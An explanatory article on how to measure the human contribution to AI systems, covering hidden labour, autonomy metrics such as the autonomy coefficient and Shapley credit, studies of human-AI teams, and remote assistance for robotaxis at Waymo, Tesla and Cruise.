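# How much of an AI system's work is done by people: measuring the human share and deciding when a system is autonomous

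## Where people enter an AI system's work

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software, sometimes with a vehicle or robot attached, that does tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as answering a question, sorting photographs or steering a car. Companies often sell these systems as autonomous, meaning they work without people. Critics answer that many are human-AI hybrids that depend on workers the customer never sees. Both claims are about the human share, which is the part of a system's work or performance credited to people. The human share can't be calculated until someone states the unit of work and the comparison, and choosing those sensibly requires knowing where people enter the system's work.

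Most current AI systems are built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers, rather than developers writing them by hand. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, give the example of a program that tells dogs from other animals. People tag each of many photographs as "dog" or "other". The procedure runs the photographs through the model, compares its answers with the tags, and adjusts the numbers to bring the answers closer to the tags. After enough rounds, the model can classify photographs that nobody has tagged. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, is first trained to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. This requires no tagging because the text already contains the right answers, but people wrote most of that text.

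A company then builds other software around the model and often assigns staff to work with it. People can contribute during training, during evaluation, and at runtime, when the finished system is doing its job.

### Training and evaluation

Some people create new material for training AI systems. Tubaro and colleagues, who surveyed and interviewed French online workers in 2017 and 2018, found people recording themselves reading short sentences aloud or asking a virtual assistant about the weather in five different ways. Other workers labelled existing material, and the price rose with the precision required. Putting an image into a simple category cost one or two cents, drawing a rectangle around an object cost less than ten cents, and marking out every pixel cost a few dollars per image. The workers did not always know what their work was for. One drew circles around tomatoes in pictures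 of salads and could only suppose that somebody found this useful. In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) describe a man who labelled pictures of "camelback couches" and first had to search the web to find out what they were.

For language models, people also write sample answers for the model to imitate, and they rate or compare the answers it produces. Developers turn those ratings into a score for reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. People also build practice tasks with a checkable result, such as a broken program and the tests that a repair must pass. The model can then attempt each task thousands of times with nobody watching, so the hours people put in are a poor guide to how much training the model gets.

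To evaluate a system, people choose the tasks, write the prompts (the instructions the model receives) and grade the results, or write a program that grades them. These choices can change the system's score substantially without changing the product that customers use.

The stages can be hard to tell apart. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed a transcriber, J., who spent six months checking a virtual assistant that was already on sale. J. listened to users' recordings, mostly 3 to 15 seconds long, compared them with the assistant's automatic transcripts, corrected the mistakes, and tagged any noises that might explain them. She did this while the product was in use, but she never answered a user. Her corrections helped engineers improve the assistant afterwards, so her hours belong to evaluation and the next round of training, and an estimate of runtime help should exclude them.

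### Four roles at runtime

The user sets the goal. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) lists what a person must still know to add two numbers on a calculator: the numbers, which operation to apply, and how to work the machine. Nearly every system has such a user, even if that person typed the instruction a month ago.

In some systems, a reviewer approves the output before it takes effect. Julie Desk, a French start-up, sold software that arranged meetings by email. Its founders first did the whole job by hand for eight months to find recurring patterns they could turn into code. Later, according to the company, the software handled 80% of the work correctly and staff corrected the other 20%. An operator still had to approve every reply before it went out, so counting only corrections would leave out the human review of the other 80%.

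An assistant, unlike a reviewer, handles only the cases that the software passes to a person for help. Gray and Suri illustrate this with the identity check that Uber introduced in 2016, in which software compares a driver's new selfie with the photograph on file. If the match fails because the driver has just shaved off his beard, the software suspends his account and sends both photographs to an online worker, who has a limited time to decide whether they show the same man. Remote staff who advise a driverless taxi have a similar role.

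A hidden worker does a task that the customer believes the machine is doing. A clear recent example is the criminal case against the founder of Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any retail website after a single tap. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the founder told investors that AI did this without human intervention, apart from a few "edge cases". Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre typed in the orders. Nate had raised more than $40 million. The office stresses in the announcement that these are accusations and that the founder is presumed innocent.

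The roles apply to tasks rather than to companies. Google Duplex, an assistant that telephoned restaurants to book tables, is a mixed case. Tubaro and colleagues report that, as of May 2019, workers stood in for the machine on up to 25% of calls.

### Three senses of "hybrid"

People who call a system a human-AI hybrid may mean that workers do tasks in place of the machine, that a user and a tool do the job together, or that the model was trained on human writing. A system can be a hybrid in one sense but not another.

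If the allegations are true, Nate was a hybrid because workers did the machine's job. The customer tapped only once, which is hardly a partnership with a tool, and no model trained on human writing completed the purchases.

An abacus and its user form a hybrid in which the user does the arithmetic and the beads keep track of it. An abacus has no hidden staff and no training data.

Suppose a firm leaves a language model running overnight to sort ten thousand old letters by subject. The model's abilities derive from text that a vast number of people wrote, so it is a hybrid by origin. But no worker reads the letters, and the user is asleep. Someone told only that the system is "a hybrid" might well think that people were helping to sort the letters overnight.

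Guest would count all three cases as involving human thought, and would count the pocket calculator too. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which machines or algorithms take over some part of human cognitive labour, however small, and people are always present in it as users, as helpers in the loop or as the inspiration. This definition is coherent, but if every system involves people, knowing that a system does so cannot help a buyer choose between two of them. Guest sorts systems by whether they replace, enhance or displace human thinking, and the answer can change with the user. A calculator does no harm to an adult who can already add, but it can keep a child from learning how. The effect on the user is worth asking about, but it is a separate question from whether the person or the machine did the sum.

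### From the chess Turk to ghost work

People suspected machines of hiding human operators long before computers existed. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen first displayed the Mechanical Turk, a figure in Ottoman dress that appeared to play strong chess by itself. A chess master inside the cabinet moved the pieces with levers and magnets. The Turk's owners exhibited it for decades, and many spectators guessed that there was a trick. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that a genuine machine would play perfectly, so the Turk's occasional errors showed that a person was controlling it. He was right that a person was inside but wrong that a machine would play perfectly, since later chess programs lost many games. The son of the Turk's last owner published the first full explanation in 1857, three years after a fire destroyed the Turk.

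Another supposed chess automaton, Mephisto, was exhibited in London in 1878 with its player in a different room. This was an early form of what engineers now call teleoperation, in which a person directly controls a machine's movement from a distance. In 1912, Leonardo Torres Quevedo built the first machine that played by itself, though it could play only one simple endgame.

In 2005 Amazon gave the Turk's name to an online labour market. The market had begun as an internal service for removing duplicates from the company's catalogue, and Amazon openly advertised it to outsiders as "artificial artificial intelligence". According to Gray and Suri, what was new was that programmers could write code that automatically posted a small task, hired whoever accepted it, checked the answer and paid the worker. In the code, a request to a person looked much like a request to a computer.

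The pay was often poor. One worker in Houston, whom Gray and Suri call Joan, made about $40 in an average ten-hour day, partly by judging pictures that social media users had flagged as offensive. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who relied on the platform full-time after an illness, describes mass rejections of finished work and account suspensions by faulty algorithms. More than 500,000 people had signed up for the platform.

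Gray and Suri named this labour "ghost work", meaning the human work behind apps, websites and AI systems that outsiders can hardly see, often because someone has hidden it. Their five-year study drew on more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses from the United States and India. They also described a "paradox of automation's last mile", in which each attempt to eliminate human labour creates new tasks for people, because engineers move on to harder applications as soon as the old ones work. Tubaro and colleagues concluded from their French fieldwork that such labour is a structural part of making AI and will not fade as the technology matures. Other scholars use the term "heteromation" for apparently automatic systems that depend on low-paid or unpaid people, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* applies it to AI generally.

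Later events partly support the paradox. Amazon Mechanical Turk shut permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). The closure also removed its workers from two other Amazon services, where customers had used them to label data and to review the output of automated systems, so the same workforce had served both training and runtime. According to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*, AI tools were increasingly outcompeting people at such work as the service was closing, though some insurance and travel firms still relied on the workers and were hurrying to find a replacement.

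Demand for human labour for AI training outlived Mechanical Turk, much as Gray and Suri would have expected. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that Amazon had tried in 2018 to reposition the platform as a tool for labelling AI training data. Analysts attributed the closure to workers moving to rival data-labelling companies such as Scale AI and Mercor. Continued demand for training labour does not show that people still do as much of any particular system's work at runtime. The ghost-work researchers established that the labour existed, who did it and on what terms, but they were not trying to measure what fraction of a system's output it accounted for.

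### Two opposite errors

Autonomy claims are easy to take at face value because a good demonstration looks the same whether or not a person is controlling the system. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who spent a year in a robotics laboratory, describes a conference speaker who asked a humanoid robot for a hug. The robot embraced the speaker, to wide applause, while an operator just out of view controlled its every movement with a headset and a remote. Nate's investors did ask questions, but prosecutors allege that the founder answered them falsely and restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed the automation rate.

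The opposite mistake is to treat any human involvement as proof that the machine does little. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed more than 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe and found evidence of AI that matched the company's offer in about 60% of them. Newspapers reported that the other 40% did no AI, but the review had only failed to find such evidence for those companies.

Just Tech goes further and calls machine autonomy in general a performance. That is exactly right for the hug. But the essay also cites the engineers who spent ten or more hours at a stretch repairing their robots. Repair is a different kind of help, because it keeps a machine working without doing the machine's task, as when mechanics maintain a lift that carries passengers.

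Even an accurate count can make the human share look too large or too small. Gray and Suri estimated that about 13,000 Uber pickups a day in the United States, or one in every 100, depended on a worker's judgement. The daily total sounds like a great deal of hidden labour, although the other 99 in every 100 went ahead without such a check. All 100 had a human driver, so the human share is tiny if the system being measured is the identity check and very large if it is the ride.

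## Choosing what the human share is a share of

Anyone estimating a human share has to make several decisions before calculating it, such as whether to count the work in Uber's identity check alone or in the whole ride.

The system boundary determines which people and machines count as part of the system. If a company answers its customers with a chatbot, the boundary might include the staff who handle questions the chatbot can't answer and exclude the engineers who repair it and the many people whose writing its model learned from. Both exclusions are reasonable, but a rival that includes its engineers will look less automated even if its chatbot is just as good.

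The job needs a definition too. A chatbot that replies to every customer and solves half of their problems does the whole job if the job is replying, but only half if the job is solving problems. The share could be counted in tickets, decisions, minutes of work or correct answers. It also implies a comparison, perhaps with the same system without its staff, or with an office that has no AI.

An invented support desk shows how much these choices matter. One day it receives 1,000 customer requests, or tickets. The AI answers and closes 850 of them alone. Staff edit the AI's drafts for another 100, at 3 minutes each, and take over the last 50 entirely, at 20 minutes each. Three people are on duty for eight hours. Without the AI, staff would need an average of 10 minutes a ticket. The company knows from trials that 800 of the 1,000 tickets end with a correct answer when the AI works alone, 930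 when people work alone, 960 when they work together, and none when neither answers. The AI can also look up and reuse replies that staff wrote earlier in the day.

These figures are enough to calculate seven different measures.

| Measure | Formula | At the support desk | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks touched | tasks in which a person took part ÷ all tasks | 150 ÷ 1,000 = 15% | How likely is a person to see a given ticket? |
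| Autonomy coefficient (α) | tasks completed without mandatory human intervention ÷ all tasks | 850 ÷ 1,000 = 0.85 | How often can the system finish without waiting for anyone? |
| Intervention rate | human interventions ÷ units of work | 150 ÷ 1,000 = 0.15 per ticket | How often must someone step in? |
| Human time share | human minutes used ÷ minutes an all-human operation would need | 1,300 ÷ 10,000 = 13% | How much of the old labour remains? |
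| Staffing bound | people on duty × minutes each ÷ minutes per task | 3 × 480 ÷ 10 = 144 tickets, or 14% | What is the most that people could have done? |
| Removal test | (result with people − result without them) ÷ result with people | (960 − 800) ÷ 960 = 17% | What would the company lose if the staff left? |
| Shapley value | average of what people add over every order of joining ÷ joint result | 545 ÷ 960 = 57% | How should the parties share the credit? |

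All of the percentages are correct, but they are not interchangeable. If a finance director heard that people deserve 57% of the credit and so kept 57% of the old payroll, the desk would have more than four times as many staff as it needs. Researchers have proposed using an information share instead for a single essay or proof, which may have no tasks to count.

### Tasks and minutes

At this desk, α and the share of tasks touched add up to one only because the calculation treats all 150 interventions as mandatory. The intervention rate can also differ from the share of tasks touched. If a supervisor had to correct 20 of the edited replies a second time, there would be 170 interventions on the same 150 tickets.

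The choice of unit makes a bigger difference. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for chemistry research, divides the number of mandatory human gates, where work stops until a person acts, by the number of consequential decisions. Suppose each ticket involves four decisions: what the customer wants, which account it concerns, whether to offer a refund and how to word the reply. The desk's rate is then 150 out of 4,000, or just under 4%, although people do as much work as before.

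A reply can count towards α even if it is wrong. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), proposes two measures that take success into account. One is the total number of human interventions on tasks the agent completed successfully. The other is the proportion of all tasks it completed successfully with at most *k* interventions each. If the support staff got all 150 of their tickets right, the AI must have got 810 of its 850 right to reach the total of 960. The desk then scores 81% for *k* = 0 and 96% for *k* = 1, whereas its α of 0.85 includes the AI's 40 wrong answers.

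Counting minutes shows how much longer staff spent on some tickets than others, which task counts leave out. The 50 tickets that staff took over were a third of those they touched but used 1,000 of their 1,300 minutes. The time share is less reliable in its denominator, the time an all-human desk would need, because no such desk exists and someone has to estimate its speed. A company that assumed 20 minutes a ticket rather than 10 would report a human share of 6.5% instead of 13%. The comparison also leaves out quality, even though the mixed desk gets 960 tickets right and the all-human desk would get 930.

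The staffing bound is mainly useful to outsiders, who can often find out how many people a company employs but can't see its logs. Three people working eight hours each have 1,440 minutes between them. At 10 minutes a ticket, they could handle at most 144 of the 1,000 tickets from start to finish, so they can't be writing most of the replies. But if a person can edit a draft in 3 minutes, they could edit 480, and they could look at all 1,000 for 86 seconds each. The bound should therefore use the shortest time in which someone could plausibly do the task being measured. Even then, it gives only the most the staff could have done, and they may have done less.

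### Removing people and dividing the credit

The removal test compares the system's performance with and without a given human input. With its staff, the desk gets 160 more tickets right than the AI does alone. Staff touched only 150 tickets, so at least 10 of the extra correct answers were on tickets that no person saw, where the AI was reusing replies that staff had written earlier. The share of tasks touched misses this help entirely. (The input removed could equally be a set of labelled examples, which is one way to value training data.)

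If the AI were removed instead, the desk would lose only 30 correct answers, or 3%. The two removal shares add up to only 20%, because 770 of the 960 correct answers would still be correct whichever party was removed. Subtracting the human 17% from 100% would therefore wrongly credit the AI with 83%.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s, has no such gap. Imagine the parties arriving one at a time, and note how much each adds on arrival. If people arrive first they add 930 correct answers, since there were none before. If they arrive after the AI, they add 160. The average is 545. The AI adds 800 or 30, an average of 415, and the two averages sum to 960. With *n* parties, one averages over all *n*! possible orders. According to *Compositional RL* (2026), which applies the method to groups of language models, no other rule meets four conditions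 at once:

- the shares add up to the joint result;
- interchangeable parties get equal shares;
- a party that never changes the result gets nothing;
- when one adds two problems together, the shares add as well.

With only two parties, the rule splits their overlap equally. People alone and the AI alone score a total of 1,730, which is 770 more than they score together, so the rule subtracts 385 from each one's solo score.

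Splitting it equally is a convention. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) describes variants that give some orders of arrival more weight than others. If the company treats the staff as an addition to an AI already installed, only one order counts and the human share is 17%, the same as in the removal test. If it treats the AI as the addition, the human share is 97%. The equal split gives 57%, halfway between the two, but someone with a good reason to prefer one order has no reason to accept that figure.

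The human share also depends on which parties are listed. Suppose the company installs a second copy of the same AI and lists it as a separate party. People now arrive first in a third of the possible orders instead of half, and their share drops from 57% to 43%, even though every ticket turns out the same.

For a business, the most serious limitation of the Shapley figure is that it doesn't account for how long people work. People need 10,000 minutes to get 930 tickets right by themselves, but they work only 1,300 minutes at the mixed desk. If they worked alone for the same 1,300 minutes, they would handle 130 tickets and answer about 121 correctly. Their Shapley share would then be 15%.

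Credit is also different from responsibility. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that methods based on Shapley values tend to put too much blame on whoever contributed most to an outcome. Their alternative takes account of what each party could have been expected to know. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) makes the related argument that records of who contributed what can serve as evidence but can't settle who is responsible when a judgement causes harm.

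### A pass mark for AI products

In *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025) propose a measure to expose products in which hidden workers stand in for AI that barely functions, which they call "Human-Instead-of-AI". They define α as the number of decisions the AI makes alone divided by the total number of decisions. A decision still counts as the AI's own if people only check it later or check an occasional sample. Under their proposed thresholds, a product marketed as AI fails if its α is below 0.5, and a healthy one should stay above 0.8. They concede that 0.5 may not suit fields such as medicine and aviation, where regulators may require more human oversight however well the software performs.

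Before launch, a system must pass two tests. Developers first run the model on stored cases and calculate the fraction of decisions in which its confidence exceeds a set level. If this fraction reaches the target, for example 0.8, they begin a shadow trial, in which a person decides the same cases as the AI without seeing its answers. Any case on which they disagree counts as requiring a human, and the fraction of remaining cases must also reach the target. A system that fails either test goes back to the engineers. After launch, the company keeps monitoring α and retrains the model if it stays too low.

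The evidence comes from a single product, which Mairittha and colleagues do not name. The original version had an α of 0.38 in operation, meaning that it made 38% of decisions alone. The procedure blocked its successor at first, when α was 0.45, and cleared it at 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering. The 0.85 is not comparable with the 0.38, because it measures how often the new system agreed with a person in the shadow trial. The paper gives no operating figure for the new system, so we can't work out from these two numbers how much human work the redesign saved.

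Agreement with a person is also an odd test of independence. People working alone at the support desk get 70 tickets in 1,000 wrong. A flawless AI would disagree with them on those 70 and score 0.93, and the procedure would mark those tickets as requiring a human even though the human got them wrong. The confidence test can instead give too high a score, since a model that is confidently wrong about everything would score 1.

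Another finding was that human time made up more than 90% of the resources the old system spent on decisions. People can account for most of the running costs of even a highly automated service, because machine time is so cheap. If the support desk pays 50 cents a minute for staff and 5 cents a ticket for the AI, staff account for $650 of the day's $700, or 93% of the cost, even though the desk's α is 0.85.

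The formula also counts all tasks equally. Suppose the AI closes 500 password-reset tickets a day, and the company then improves its website so that those customers no longer need to ask. The AI now closes 350 tickets out of 500, and α falls from 0.85 to 0.70, although the AI is as good as before and the staff have the same work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) instead defines autonomy by the most complex class of tasks that an agent can finish reliably without help, judging complexity by how many steps a person would expect a task to take. Losing the password requests wouldn't change this measure. But it is a level rather than a share, so the company couldn't use it to work out how often its staff have to step in.

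Then someone must decide which interventions were mandatory. If the 100 edits only made curt replies friendlier, the AI could have closed those tickets too, and α is 0.95. With the same software, α would be 0 if the company required a supervisor to approve every reply. By this definition, α is also 0 for the scheduling firm Julie Desk, whose operators approved every email, though the firm might have claimed 0.8 because its software was right 80% of the time.

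A practical way to tell whether an intervention was mandatory is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. It was optional if the reply goes out anyway after five minutes, and mandatory if the customer waits indefinitely. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, an agent needs approval only for actions that break an explicit security policy, which makes mandatory interventions easier to count reproducibly. But even an all-knowing agent would need approval for some tasks, so a low autonomy score might reflect a strict policy rather than a weak agent.

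### How people and AI perform together

The removal test and the Shapley value require scores for people alone, the AI alone and both together. The combined score has to be measured rather than calculated from the other two, because experiments show that the contributions don't simply add.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). *Confirmation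 bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outscored about 70% of people without it. The combinations again fell short of the better party alone (*g* = −0.35), but only 171 of the comparisons included the AI by itself, so most of this research can't support a removal test or a Shapley value. Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the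 task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

Two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues described in 2024 show how this can affect a human share. Both used the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI.

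The removal test gives people 19% of the credit for the bird result. For the hotel reviews it gives them −6%, because the AI would have done better without them. The Shapley value gives people 37% of the credit for the reviews, because it averages the harm they did to the AI's score with the 55% they would have got right alone. Much of that 55% may be luck, since tossing a coin would get 50% right if half the reviews were fake. In that case, counting only the improvement over a coin toss reduces the human share to about 3%. At the support desk, zero is a sensible score for having neither people nor AI, because an unanswered ticket is never correct.

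Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out mathematically when a combination of a person and an AI beats both. If their answer stands whenever they agree, only disagreements can change the score. In these cases, the combination beats both if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when the final decision follows the person, and the AI is right more often than wrong when it follows the AI. The result therefore depends on how well the pair settles disagreements, which their solo scores don't measure.

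They then examined seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision. In three of them, doctors using the AI did better than either the doctors or the AI alone. In the other four, the AI alone did better than the doctors alone. In a study of knee scans, radiologists were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI, which scored 80% by itself. When they kept their own diagnosis over the AI's suggestion, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Doctors who did the same when looking at video clips of bowel lesions were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. Their overall accuracy was 80% with the AI, compared with 77% alone and 73% for the AI. However, five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may have been easier or harder to spot than those of a real tool.

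People may need practice to learn when to overrule an AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies from the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Among comparisons where the AI explained its suggestions, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when people got this feedback (*g* = 0.30) and clearly did worse when they didn't (*g* = −0.31). No study varied the feedback experimentally, so the feedback may not be the cause. Still, a human share measured in someone's first hour with a new tool may be quite different from their share a month later.

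The people who perform best alone do not necessarily get the most out of an AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann gave reasoning problems to 667 people. Working with GPT-4o raised scores by 29 percentage points over working alone, and working with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised them by 23. The ability to solve problems with AI was distinct from the ability to solve them alone. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with the AI, but not when working alone. Both models are now far behind the best available, and a stronger AI would solve more of the problems by itself, leaving less for people to add.

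Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, looked more closely at the problems in this experiment that the AI could not solve alone. People still did better on them with the AI than without it, so they can't have been merely copying its answers. Riedl and Rosas divide what a pair knows about the right answer into four parts: what only the person knows, what only the AI knows, what both know, and what comes out only when they work together. The two solo scores and the joint score give three equations for these four unknowns, so the scores alone can't determine them. The support desk has the same difficulty, because its overlap of 770 correct answers is a net figure and could hide tickets that neither party could have solved without the other.

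An AI's score on a standard test is no substitute for measuring how well a person and the AI perform together. *ChatBench* took 396 questions from a widely used test and had people answer them in conversation with one of two language models. The accuracy of the models on their own did not predict the accuracy of people using them. One reason, according to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), is that an AI adds little for an expert who already has the same information, however useful it would be to a beginner.

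Even within one profession, how much people add to an AI's work differs by task. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and found that clinicians working with a language model did not always beat the model alone. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, an AI averaged 33.80 points on five cases, physicians with AI 33.62, and physicians alone 28.97, so removing the physicians would not have measurably lowered the AI's score. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* tested explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Health professionals gave a score of at least 4 for medical validity to an estimated 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised, 65% of the texts physicians wrote alone and 53% of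 the AI's own. Without the physicians' revisions, more than a third of the high ratings would have been lost.

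## Counting human help to vehicles and robots

Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but remote staff step in when the software can't reliably determine what to do. How much the staff contribute depends on how often they step in and what they can do. In remote assistance, a person gives the machine information or advice while it keeps control, whereas in teleoperation the person takes control.

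### How a robotaxi gets advice

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, described its procedure in a letter to U.S. Senator Edward Markey on February 17, 2026:

1. The driving software meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request. It may do this even when it could carry on alone.
2. The request goes to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of question.
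3. The software keeps control of the car and continues to work on the problem. According to Waymo, it resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers.
4. If it hasn't, the agent answers the question or suggests a path. The exchange usually takes seconds.
5. The software compares the advice with what the car's sensors detect, then follows it, delays or rejects it. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car.

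In one case Waymo filmed, an agent proposed a route and the car waited before taking it because a cyclist was about to cross. Other requests, such as to check whether a car is empty or clean, have little to do with driving. A senior group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, police and towing.

Other companies gave Markey similar accounts. At Motional, an agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents approve manoeuvres that would take a car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks should still be safe if a request goes unanswered, because they can pull off the freeway by themselves.

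That is reassuring about safety, but whether the help was mandatory depends on how one defines the job. The truck can avoid a crash alone by parking safely beside the freeway, though it may need the agent to deliver its load to the warehouse.

### When remote staff can drive

Tesla gives its staff more power. According to Tesla's letter to Markey of March 26, 2026, they can change a car's path, nudge it a short way forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a stuck car without waiting for someone to reach it.

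Delay matters more in teleoperation than in remote assistance, because in remote assistance the car's software is still steering and braking. Suppose the camera picture takes 150 milliseconds to reach a teleoperator and the operator's command takes as long to return. A car travelling at 30 mph moves 4 metres in that time, not counting the operator's reaction time. At 10 mph it moves 1.3 metres.

Waymo has a much more limited tool of this kind. If a car stops in a traffic lane on a fast road, a specially trained agent could make it roll onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

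Tesla's crash reports confirm that its staff have driven cars remotely on public streets. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, which summarises an analysis by the website Electrek, counts five collisions under remote control among Tesla's 36 robotaxi incident reports. Two happened in August 2026, one with a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph and one with a dumpster at about 1 mph. Two earlier collisions, with a metal fence and a construction barrier, happened at 8 and 9 mph. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, a safety monitor was sitting behind the wheel both times.

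These reports show that staff took control at least five times. They can't be used to calculate a rate, because Tesla does not publish the number of takeovers that ended without a collision. They also can't show that remote staff drive worse than the software, since staff take over in difficult situations that the software has failed to get out of.

### What Waymo's staffing rules out

Waymo's figures are enough to calculate a staffing bound for its agents. *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, including the Event Response Team. Each week, the fleet of 3,000 vehicles drove more than 4 million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides.

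A week has 168 hours, so the agents worked 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours, or 705,600 minutes. That is at most 1.8 agent-minutes per ride, or 10.6 seconds per mile. There was one agent for every 43 vehicles.

Remote drivers can't have been controlling most of the cars. A remote driver handles one car at a time, so 70 agents could have driven at most 70 of the 3,000 cars at once, or 2.3%. Many of the cars would have been parked or charging, so it is fairer to compare the agents' hours with the hours of driving. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, 4 million miles takes 200,000 hours. The agents' 11,760 hours are 5.9% of that, which is the highest possible human time share if the job is driving. The real share must have been lower, because agents also wait for requests, talk to police and look for litter.

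The bound can't show how often agents helped or whether their help was decisive. The staff could have answered about ten requests on every ride if each took an agent 10 seconds, but could have helped on fewer than one ride in five if each took 10 minutes. In 10 seconds, an agent might free a passenger who would otherwise have sat in a stationary car for an hour, or might confirm something the software was about to do anyway.

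It also covers only the 70 agents. Waymo's letter says these agents are a small part of the fleet's staff, which also includes mechanics, electricians, depot workers and professional drivers who test the technology. Some help comes from people outside the company. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that police officers or firefighters had to move stuck Waymo cars at least six times in the months before March 2026. If the fleet had relied on such help often, a count of Waymo's own agents would have made it look more autonomous than it was.

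The February figures are already dated. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September. Waymo may have hired more agents since February, so dividing February's 70 agents by September's rides could understate the human share. Hubbard also found that nearly half the miles now carry no passenger, so the amount of help per passenger mile is almost double the amount per mile driven.

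### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, disclosed some of its intervention figures. California had suspended its driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The New York Times reported the following month that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, and that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance for 2–4% of their driving time. He wrote that a car opened a remote assistance session every four or five miles, and that many sessions ended before anyone looked at them. Cruise told CNBC that it had about one remote agent for every 15 to 20 vehicles.

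These numbers are compatible. A car that opened a session every five miles would average one session on a five-mile ride, so a large share of rides could have included a request even though the car drove without assistance at least 96% of the time. The 1.5 workers per vehicle included everyone who kept the fleet running, and there were between 22 and 30 of these workers for each remote agent.

Waymo's staffing reveals little about how often its cars requested help. If they had sent one request every five miles, as Cruise's did, they would have sent 800,000 a week, or two per ride, and the 70 agents could have spent 53 seconds on each. The staffing is equally consistent with one request in a hundred rides. There is no reason to think Waymo's rate in 2026 resembled Cruise's in 2023.

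### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Among other things, he asked for the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip, and for the proportion of sessions in which a person's input changed the vehicle's driving plan. Those two figures would supply most of the information that a staffing bound lacks. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene.

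Their reasons differed. Tesla cited trade secrets, and Nuro said that details could create security vulnerabilities. May Mobility said that its rate changes constantly and that the companies' numbers would not be comparable without a standard definition. Waymo argued that rivals could learn about its engineering progress, and that the raw number of requests was "not material" because the software resolves most of them itself.

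Counts of help requests are hard to compare between companies. A company that programs its cars to request help early and often will record more requests than one whose cars request it only when stuck, though its staff may do no more work. This is a reason to publish three numbers instead of one: requests sent, requests a person answered, and answers that changed what the car did. Waymo would probably look better on the second and third than on the first.

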